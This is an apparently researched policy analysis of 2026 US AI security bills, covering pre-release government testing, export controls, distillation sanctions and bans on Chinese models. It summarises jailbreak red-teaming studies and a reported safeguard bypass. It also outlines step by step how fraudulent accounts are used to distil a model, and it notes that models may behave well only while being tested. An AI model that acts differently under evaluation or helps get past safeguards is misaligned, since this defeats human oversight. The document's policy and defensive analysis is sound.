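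A new AI Risk Board within NIST would develop the tests for deciding which AI abilities are dangerous enough to meet the bill's threshold. NIST, the NSA, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the cybersecurity agency CISA would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some who work for AI developers. Members would need security clearance and would have to disclose their financial ties. They could not vote on matters that would directly benefit them or their employers. The board would also recommend security measures and ways for developers to assess the risks from their own staff.

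The bill would revive the test-bed that Congress dropped in 2024. Operators of critical infrastructure, and the firms that write their software, could use it to test an unreleased model against their own systems. This may be the most valuable part of the bill. If a test revealed a serious flaw in the software that controls a gas pipeline, the operator would have up to three weeks to fix it before foreign hackers could use the same model to look for it.

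The NSA would then give the developer security guidance based on the tests, covering threats to the model and the ways foreign actors might use it to hack infrastructure, design weapons or extend their surveillance. But the developer wouldn't have to follow the guidance. Once it had registered the model with NIST and waited 21 days, it could release the model regardless of the test results.

Under Warner's bill, a company that didn't give the NSA access on time would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the guidance. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets a minimum of $1 million a day. Warner's bill also has a large loophole, because the Attorney General must first give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. A company could release a model without telling the NSA, wait for the notice, comply within the week and apparently pay nothing.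 A foreign intelligence service could use the model in the meantime. An open-weight developer could not avoid the fine this way, because it can't recall its weights.

Like the EU AI Act, the bill has a gap for models that a company uses only internally, because the 21 days count back from the date a model goes on the market.

The weights also need protection while the NSA tests them. Sending the government a copy would give spies another place to steal them from, and the bill's testing provisions call only for a "secure environment", without specifying a level of security. The bill requires "access", so the NSA could perhaps test the model on the developer's own machines. That would avoid making a copy but would bring outsiders into the most protected part of the company, which RAND's SL4 forbids.

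### The bills that senators blocked

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance the AI Emergency Button Act, which would create a "kill switch" for AI. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy cited safety reasons.

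The other was Warner's AI safety bill, which a Republican objection blocked, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). This was probably the proposal to give the government 45 days' access to a model before release, since Kennedy's bill dealt with shutting AI down. The 45-day period is more than twice as long as the one in Warner's July text.

Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip debate and a recorded vote, but any one senator can stop it by objecting. The objections therefore don't show how a majority would have voted.

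Supporters of compulsory access, such as Gottheimer, think that a company under pressure to release a product can't be left to decide whether the government sees it first. But President Trump promised that same month not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, and the administration's scheme rules out compulsory approval. A 45-day wait is a long time for a company whose rivals might release something better in the meantime, though a law that bound every developer would impose the same wait on them all.

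Senators were also negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November election.

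On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer published an outline for a sweeping AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Because the current Congress ends in January, the outline is more likely to shape legislation in the next one.

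### The June order and its voluntary tests

Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up the voluntary scheme that these bills would replace or strengthen. It required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to decide which models to test. Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. Mills reports that the order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, and that it expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

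Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for a company to train its model to fail the exact tasks, or to refuse those tasks and little else. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking how good the tests are. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework worked.

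The order covers less than the bills do, since it concentrates on cyberattacks, while Gottheimer and Lawler would also cover weapons. The next president could also revoke it. H.R. 9363, in a June version from the House Science Committee (2026), would give voluntary testing a firmer basis by writing it into law. Companies outside foreign adversary countries could agree to classified or unclassified evaluations for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The bill would also have the government evaluate defences against the seven threats that section 1512 lists for the Pentagon.

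Some Republicans welcomed the order because it would keep the government informed. At a House hearing that week, a member said the president was "right to act" and warned that the government "cannot be the last to understand" what these models can do, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. LawAI reports that senior officials had even considered a compulsory licence like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

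### How the Commerce Department restricted two models

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could take a model off the market without a new licensing law. Researchers had reported a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The bypass could have given users unrestricted help finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Commerce responded with a letter telling Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving foreign nationals access to it, including those on its own staff.

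| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce sends the letter, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts Mythos 5 for about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the restrictions on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores worldwide access to Fable 5 |

Although the letter didn't forbid Americans to use the models, Mills reports that Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it couldn't exclude only foreigners at short notice. A chatbot company may know a customer's email address and payment card but not their citizenship.

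*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes that month's events as an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. In October, a Lawfare analysis went further and called the result a licensing system in practice. It noted that OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After what happened to Anthropic, a company might well treat such a request as an order.

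The restrictions probably did some good if they kept the bypass away from foreign hackers until Anthropic had improved its safeguards. But they also took the models away from people who used them to find and repair flaws. The trusted companies had to wait two weeks for their exemption. A law with provisions for such an emergency could have let defenders keep their access.

### What existing export law can force

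Commerce's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. It usually does this through published rules, but it can also use an "is-informed" letter, the kind Anthropic received, to tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect without public comment, and the act exempts such decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge agencies in court. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

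The restriction on Anthropic's own staff follows from an older idea called a "deemed export". If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law can treat this as an export to China, even though the technology never left the country. US permanent residents are exempt.

Mills calls the letter the first direct use of export controls on model weights. The Biden administration had written a rule in January 2025 that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, just before companies had to comply.

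Export law is still an awkward substitute for testing. It can stop a transfer, but it doesn't give the government a general right to examine a model beforehand. It does little to stop American criminals, or foreign agents who convincingly pose as American customers. Published technology generally falls outside export rules, so Commerce would have to act before a developer released open weights.

There is also some doubt about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In past guidance, Commerce has treated running software in the cloud as a service, because the customer never receives the software. Anthropic could have argued that a foreign user who types a question receives an answer, not the model. Instead, the company negotiated and had both models available again within three weeks, so no court ruled on the question.

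### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord. According to Lau and colleagues, the companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review what the auditors find.

Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work about a month before they have a common standard to apply. They could use the time to learn how each company operates, but a company could also choose its auditor before knowing how demanding the audit will be.

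The accord has no fines, and the companies' record in September suggests both why it might work and why it might not. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and then announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. No law required either step. The next day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Outside auditors are useful mainly when the public isn't watching, because a company that is cautious under public scrutiny can be careless without it.

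Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote letters in the autumn asking for more than the voluntary measures provide.

### What a test of a few weeks can show

A short test is better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If the model breaks into a well-defended simulated network on the third day, the testers know it can do so, but if it fails for three weeks, they know only that their methods didn't work. Users may later find better instructions or connect the model to tools that the testers never tried.

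The same applies to safeguards. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to get past them and all fail. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that every one fails is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance is about 5 percent when *p* is 3 in 10,000, so the testers can be fairly confident that the success rate is no higher. But if the public makes a million similar attempts, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would still produce about 300 successes. Real attackers will probably do better, because they learn from one another's failures.

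*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment with filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The company offered a reward for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a later version, which refused fewer harmless requests. In about a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

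Twenty-five government testers working eight hours a day would also put in 3,000 hours over the 15 working days in Warner's three weeks. On this evidence, they could easily miss a jailbreak that the public would find soon after release. Government testers might be more skilled, and having the weights would help them, but the government would need a great many testers to match the public's effort for long.

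The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a model may behave well only while being tested. Developers also change models after release by updating them, adding tools and loosening filters that annoy customers. A test result from March may therefore be a poor guide to the version on sale in September, and Warner's bill doesn't specify when an updated model needs a new test. Commerce acted in June because of a problem discovered after release, which a test beforehand might not have prevented.

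### Can any model be made proof against jailbreaks?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, whereas a real adversary changes tactics after a failure.

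Better filters would solve only part of the problem, because the same request can be innocent or harmful. A network administrator and a foreign hacker may both ask a model to find the flaws in the same program. An attacker can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests, perhaps across several accounts or several companies' models, and combine the answers. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to the administrator.

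Still, safeguards can make misuse slower and harder. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the filters cut the success rate of a large set of computer-generated attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. That would stop many amateurs and force a more capable attacker to make more attempts, giving the company more chances to notice and close the account. It would do less against a foreign intelligence service that can spend months on one good method.

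A law requiring a jailbreak-proof model would therefore ban frontier models or, more likely, go unenforced. A more realistic rule would be based on how many hours skilled testers needed to find a serious bypass, how much prohibited help the bypass gave them, and how quickly the company could detect and block it. The government could then set stricter requirements for a model that can help design a biological weapon than for one that can only write convincing scam emails.

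### Should one agency both set and apply the standard?

The proposals divide the work very differently.

| | Who decides what is dangerous | Who tests | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's July bill | The AI Risk Board at NIST | The NSA | The developer; the Attorney General can act only if it withholds access |
| June order | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | A programme headed by the NSA | The developer |
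| June letter to Anthropic | Commerce | Outside researchers reported the bypass | Commerce |

An agency that handles the whole testing process can move quickly, as Commerce did, and is easy to blame if something goes wrong. But it can also quietly change the test if a politically favoured company fails, or use vague standards to put pressure on a company it dislikes. Commerce's letter was open to suspicion of such pressure because the Pentagon and Anthropic had clashed in February.

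Testing would worsen the NSA's conflict of interest over software flaws. A model that is good at finding unknown flaws would be as useful to the NSA's own hackers as to China's, and under Warner's bill the agency would have it at least three weeks before the public. The law could bar the NSA from using models it receives for testing for any other purpose, and require it to tell software makers about any flaws it finds during testing.

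Warner's division of labour deals with some of this. The NSA has the classified knowledge the tests need, while a board with several agencies and outside experts would decide what counts as dangerous. Its weakness is that only the developer can act on a bad result. Congress could fix this by letting the Commerce Secretary delay a release for a short, fixed period when the NSA reports a danger that meets the board's standard, with a right of appeal to a court that can hear classified evidence.

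California is trying another approach. In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Lau and colleagues describe as state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Private evaluators could test more models than a small government team and would have no use of their own for the flaws they found. But they would lack the NSA's secret knowledge of foreign hackers and the nuclear laboratories' knowledge of weapons. They could take over routine tests of safeguards while the government tests for dangers that only it knows enough about.

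## Bills against copying a model through its answers

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, can copy much of what a model can do even when its weights are secure. Most rules on model security concern access to the weights, so they don't cover distillation. Members of Congress have introduced at least four bills on the problem since April 2026, with measures ranging from voluntary guidance to mandatory sanctions.

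### How the copying works

Suppose a company wants its own model to write software as well as Anthropic's Claude does. It could:

1. buy access from a reseller with thousands of accounts, so that no single account attracts attention
2. send 100,000 programming tasks through those accounts
3. run the programs that come back and discard the ones that fail
4. train its own model on the rest
5. find the tasks its model still gets wrong, and ask Claude more questions like them

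During training, the new model reads a task and the beginning of Claude's solution, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The company adjusts the model's weights to make the word Claude wrote more probable. After enough examples, the new model can write similar solutions to tasks Claude was never given.

A copier can also use the original model to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. The copier's model can then attempt a problem many times and learn from the highest-scoring attempts, so it isn't limited to imitating Claude's answers.

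Distillation works best for abilities that are visible in the answers, such as a style of explanation or the order in which an AI agent uses its tools. Reasoning is harder to copy when the developer hides it from users. In some of the prompts Anthropic saw, users asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

A copy mostly doesn't pick up knowledge that the copier's questions didn't cover. In 2023, early imitations of ChatGPT picked up its confident style but improved little at tasks missing from their training examples. The copier also doesn't get the original's weights or training methods, so it has to collect answers again when a better model comes out. The copy is also likely to lack the original's safeguards, since someone who wants good code has no reason to collect refusals.

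Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They can do it better than outsiders because they see the probability the large model gave to every possible next word, not just the word it produced. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published small models that it had made much better at mathematics by training them on about 800,000 examples, mostly from its own R1 model. Some companies also let customers distil their models under contract. Covert distillation is done without the owner's permission, often under false identities.

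### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed questions meant to copy Claude with unrelated customers' questions.

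| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic traced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

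MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1 percent. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its questions to the new model within 24 hours.

It is hard to dismiss the whole story as one competitor's complaint. Other American companies noticed some of the same activity, and OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In April the White House said the government had its own information about "industrial-scale" campaigns, mainly from China, and the September warning from the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six companies. Still, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and published its conclusions without the underlying data.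 It also used the findings to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

DeepSeek had denied an earlier accusation about OpenAI's models. It told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, although its web training data probably included AI-written text. This reply doesn't address Anthropic's later, more specific claims, but it raises a real difficulty, because a model can pick up another model's habits from public web pages without anyone having extracted them.

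### How much of China's progress is copied?

The November report by the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party goes beyond accusing particular companies. Its third finding is that "much" of China's "apparent progress" depends on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. The chairs drew partly on classified briefings, so the public can check only some of the evidence.

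*From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a Just Security article from the spring that favours strong action, is more cautious. It argues that the size and persistence of the campaigns show the copying is valuable to Chinese developers, but that the public record doesn't show how central it is to any one developer.

The number of exchanges isn't enough to judge how much they helped the copying model. Even at 1,000 words an answer, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 150 million words, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a frontier model. But the last stages of training use far less text, and in DeepSeek's own experiment, 800,000 good examples were enough to improve a small model. An exchange may also be only one step in a longer task. If a coding task takes 30 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million would amount to about 430,000 tasks.

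If copying explains most of China's progress, stopping it would considerably lengthen the American lead. If it only saves Chinese developers a few months of work on models they could build anyway, sanctions would achieve less, and their cost to American companies would be harder to justify.

### The October bill leaves everything voluntary

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, thinks the copying is part of a strategy. He told Johnson that countries such as China may prefer to stay six to 12 months behind and "distill and steal" for 5 to 10 percent of the cost. If the American market then faltered, they could use the savings to leap ahead. This is possible, but a country that relied on copying might lack the experience needed to lead.

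In October Harrigan and George Whitesides, a co-chair of the AI safety caucus, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct NIST to write standards and best practices for preventing distillation by organisations that are from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or that work for companies based there. NIST's director could also name people and organisations as threats. Government and industry would work together in a new "AI Cybersecurity Roundtable" to write standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

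All of these standards would be voluntary, so a developer could ignore them and let any paying customer ask its model an unlimited number of questions. Voluntary standards are less worrying here than for other kinds of security, because developers have a good commercial reason to prevent copying: they lose customers to the copies.

The bill may be most useful for requiring NIST to first define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models, since the two sanctions bills need a better definition than they have.

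### Two bills that would impose sanctions

Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. In November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it.

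The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, is stricter. Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced it on 5 August with one other Republican and two Democrats, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee.

Both bills would have the Commerce Department identify foreign actors that copy models, along with the resellers that help them, and publish a list of attackers, but the bills differ on what would happen after that.

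| | House bill | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the copiers | Within 180 days | Within 180 days |
| Entity List | Agencies vote on whether to add a company | Commerce must add it |
| Copying before the first assessment ends | Doesn't lead to a vote | Counts |
| Freezing assets and banning transactions | The president may do so | The president must do so, or issue a waiver |

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods, software and technology. In the version of the House bill that Huizenga introduced, the first vote on additions to the list is due by day 210, but it covers only copying that takes place after the first assessment, which may take 180 days. If the government used all the time allowed, the vote would cover about a month of copying. The campaigns that Anthropic reported wouldn't be covered, although the president could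 still impose sanctions for them.

Both bills define the offence broadly. It covers extracting a closed model's abilities to train another model by using false credentials, evading access controls, or merely breaking terms of service that forbid such training. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that these terms are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. Sanctions would therefore depend partly on how a company had worded its terms at the time.

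Neither bill sets a minimum number of questions, and both count any foreigner as a potential copier, not only someone from China or Russia. A student in Paris who broke Anthropic's terms by training a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers would fit the definition. If the government identified the student, the BLADE Act would require the president to impose sanctions or issue a waiver. An American student who did the same would face no penalty under either bill. Officials would probably not pursue the student in Paris, but the law shouldn't rely on that. Maldonado's proposed definition, which requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, would exclude the student and still cover the campaigns Anthropic describes.

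Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each listed company, because much of it would come from the company's American competitors. The bills let officials infer a copier's purpose from the pattern of questions or from how closely their timing fits the development of another model. This is reasonable because copiers rarely disclose their purpose, but it makes mistakes more likely. A public summary would let a wrongly accused company respond to the evidence against it.

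### Would sanctions stop the copying?

The House chairs made "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" one of their five groups of recommendations. Being put on the Entity List may do little harm to companies that copy models. A company that already uses false names to buy access to Claude won't be put off by a new licence requirement. According to the chairs' report, an American developer said in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer already on the list, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

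Chips offer more leverage, since anyone copying a model still needs them to train the new one. But the US government already restricts exports of the best chips to China, and IAPS notes that DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips anyway.

Freezing a company's assets and forbidding Americans to deal with it would hurt the company more. This could also address the chairs' complaint about American firms that supply training data, because those firms would have to stop selling to a blocked developer. Just Security warns of side effects, including more customer checks by American cloud companies and legal uncertainty for firms that have built products on a blocked developer's open-weight models.

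Just Security prefers optional sanctions because the president can offer not to impose them if a developer stops copying. But the government already had discretion to punish copiers, and by mid-October it had not used it to put any on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

The BLADE Act's waiver is a sensible compromise, since the president could still bargain but would have to give Congress a reason for sparing a company. The bill's weakness is that it doesn't provide for lifting sanctions when a company stops copying models. The president could use the waiver to lift them, but a company would have more reason to stop if the law promised relief.

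IAPS would also have Congress treat extraction as connected to trade secret theft, which would allow sanctions under a 2022 law on intellectual property. The legal argument is awkward, because the developer shows the model's answers to every paying customer and American trade secret law generally permits reverse engineering. The law doesn't permit getting secrets by misrepresentation, so the fake accounts would again matter more than the copying. Johnson points out that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from writers and artists who say the companies trained models on their work without permission.

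### What stopping the copying would cost

None of the four bills requires developers to take specific measures against copying. A future law could, but each likely measure has drawbacks.

**Identity checks** make it harder to open thousands of accounts. But a developer that asked every customer for a passport would hold many sensitive documents and know who had asked what. Resellers could get around the checks by paying real people for the use of their names. Anthropic says copiers most often exploited special access for education, security research and start-ups, so it has tightened verification there. Some of the burden will therefore fall on students and researchers with little money.

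Rate limits cap how many questions an account can ask. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A cap low enough to stop the copiers would probably drive away ordinary customers, unless the developer could tell which accounts belonged to the same campaign and apply a single limit to them.

**Detection** looks for that kind of pattern, such as shared payment methods or tens of thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill. Mistakes are the main problem. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to copiers, and its software catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 950 copiers and 9,990 innocent customers. The innocent customers could include a shop whose chatbot sends thousands of nearly identical requests, or an academic who runs the same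 test repeatedly. Before closing accounts, the developer would need to look more closely at what customers write.

Developers can also make answers less useful to copiers. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic began restricting users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which copiers had used to draw out Claude's reasoning. Researchers who edit conversations to study how a model behaves may lose that method. Maldonado asks Congress to explicitly protect academic research, open-source development and security testing, although protecting this work from sanctions wouldn't require companies to keep features such as conversation editing.

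**Sharing warnings** would probably bring the most benefit for the effort, because a reseller banned by one developer can move to the next. The companies already have a group for this, the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust law was holding them back. Just Security argues that sharing narrow technical warnings would probably be legal, but that cautious company lawyers will slow it down until the government clearly confirms this.

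In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks introduced a bill to remove that doubt. Whitesides and Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, led the House version. According to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information in good faith solely to deal with AI security risks. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption. Google and the Law Reform Institute, the group behind the Just Security article, support the bill.

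The bill could harm competition. A list of suspicious accounts could reveal a competitor's customers, and several companies could use shared warnings to shut out a start-up that had done nothing wrong. The bill would also let companies coordinate to delay or limit the release of high-risk models if they give written notice first. That power has little to do with distillation, and it is much easier to abuse than a list of fraudulent accounts because a delay that competitors agree on can protect their profits as well as the public. Congress could pass the exemption for warnings and debate the power to delay releases separately.

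## Bills to keep Chinese-made models out of government systems

The bills on distillation try to stop Chinese developers from learning from American models. Other rules aim to keep Chinese models out of American government systems. These rules are based on where a model comes from, not how well its developer protects it, so a federal agency would have to reject a Chinese model even if it were better protected than an American model the agency could use.

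The main argument for such a rule is that a hostile developer can tamper with its own model before release, without having to break in. Sending data abroad is a separate risk that depends on how people use the model. A ban by origin applies equally to DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' text to a Chinese company, and to open-weight models run on American servers, which send the developer nothing.

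### The two bans already in force

Section 1532 of the 2026 NDAA gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to remove certain AI from the Pentagon's systems, according to ETO, the research group that runs the AGORA database. The section names DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a broader ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and on AI under foreign influence or control. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the ban also covers companies on specific lists.

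Contractors also can't use the banned AI in their work for defence or intelligence agencies, but apparently they could still use a Chinese model for commercial customers. Freshfields describes the section as applying "during performance of contracts" with those agencies and compares it to the 2019 ban on Huawei equipment.

The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training, evaluation, and military activities that support work such as counterterrorism. The military needs some exceptions because it may face these models in a conflict, and American analysts can't learn how a system that uses one fails without running the model. In July, a Chinese military tender for a cyber training facility required DeepSeek, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

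According to the Congressional Research Service, section 6604 directs the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines requiring intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek or its successors from their systems. The section does not cover other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot. Several large intelligence agencies, including the NSA, belong to the Pentagon and must also follow section 1532, which makes this gap smaller.

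In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, urged the Commerce Secretary to extend the existing bans beyond DeepSeek and to stop all government contractors from using more Chinese models (IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026)). The first request is odd because section 1532 already covers other Chinese developers. The Pentagon may have focused on DeepSeek because Congress named it.

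### The No Adversarial AI Act

Neither ban covers most civilian agencies. In June 2025, Senators Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, proposed the *No Adversarial AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) to cover those agencies. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which deals with security risks in what the government buys, would have 60 days to list AI that a foreign adversary produced or developed. The White House budget office would publish the list within 180 days of enactment, and the council would update it at least every 180 days.

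A public list would save each purchasing officer from investigating every model. But developers often release several new versions in six months, so the list would work better if it named developers or model families. According to CongressDocket's *A bill to protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*, the owner of a listed product could certify that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it, and the council would then decide whether to take the product off the list.

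Summaries of the House version differ on what agencies would have to do. Digital Policy Alert's *No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142) was introduced to House of Representatives* describes a ban on acquiring or using listed AI, with exceptions for purposes such as research if the agency gives written notice. PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* describes a duty to "review and consider" excluding listed AI, so an agency could comply and still keep it. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in June 2026.

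The House committee chairs' joint report of November 2026 recommends a broader ban that would also cover some private companies.

| Measure | Which AI | Who couldn't use it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | DeepSeek, High Flyer, and other AI from or influenced by the four countries | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | Law |
| Section 6604 | DeepSeek and its successors | Intelligence agencies | Law |
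| No Adversarial AI Act | AI on a published list | Federal executive agencies | Bill, lapses in January 2027 |
| House chairs' recommendation | Chinese-developed models | Federal agencies, contractors in federal work, and operators of high-risk infrastructure functions | Proposal |

### How widely American companies use Chinese models

The government buys software from companies that may use Chinese models, so a ban's effectiveness depends partly on which models those companies use. The chairs' report puts Chinese models at 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model website over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an engineer may download models without using them and a large company may need only one copy to serve millions of customers.

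The investigators' three case studies are more informative:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer identified the original.

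Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid the Chinese developers, so a search of company accounts would have missed both. IANS also reports that the committees believe hosting the models on American servers makes it much less likely that users' data will go straight to China.

Companies choose these models because they work well, are easy to adapt and cost little. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. In September 2025 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). But by 2026 NIST was reporting that DeepSeek's V4 cost less than other models of similar capability.

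### The comparison with Huawei

In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The House Homeland Security Committee sees the same pattern in cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI, which were in wide use before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025. The committee expects AI to be harder to remove, because a company can rename a model and build it into another product, which makes it harder to find than a radio on a phone mast.

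The comparison explains well why the models spread, but it probably exaggerates how hard it would be to remove them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model also doesn't change unless its user changes it, whereas network equipment usually needs updates from its maker. A Chinese developer could still raise prices or withhold newer versions, and the committee reports that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

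### What CAISI's tests found

CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's online service, so the results concern the models themselves.

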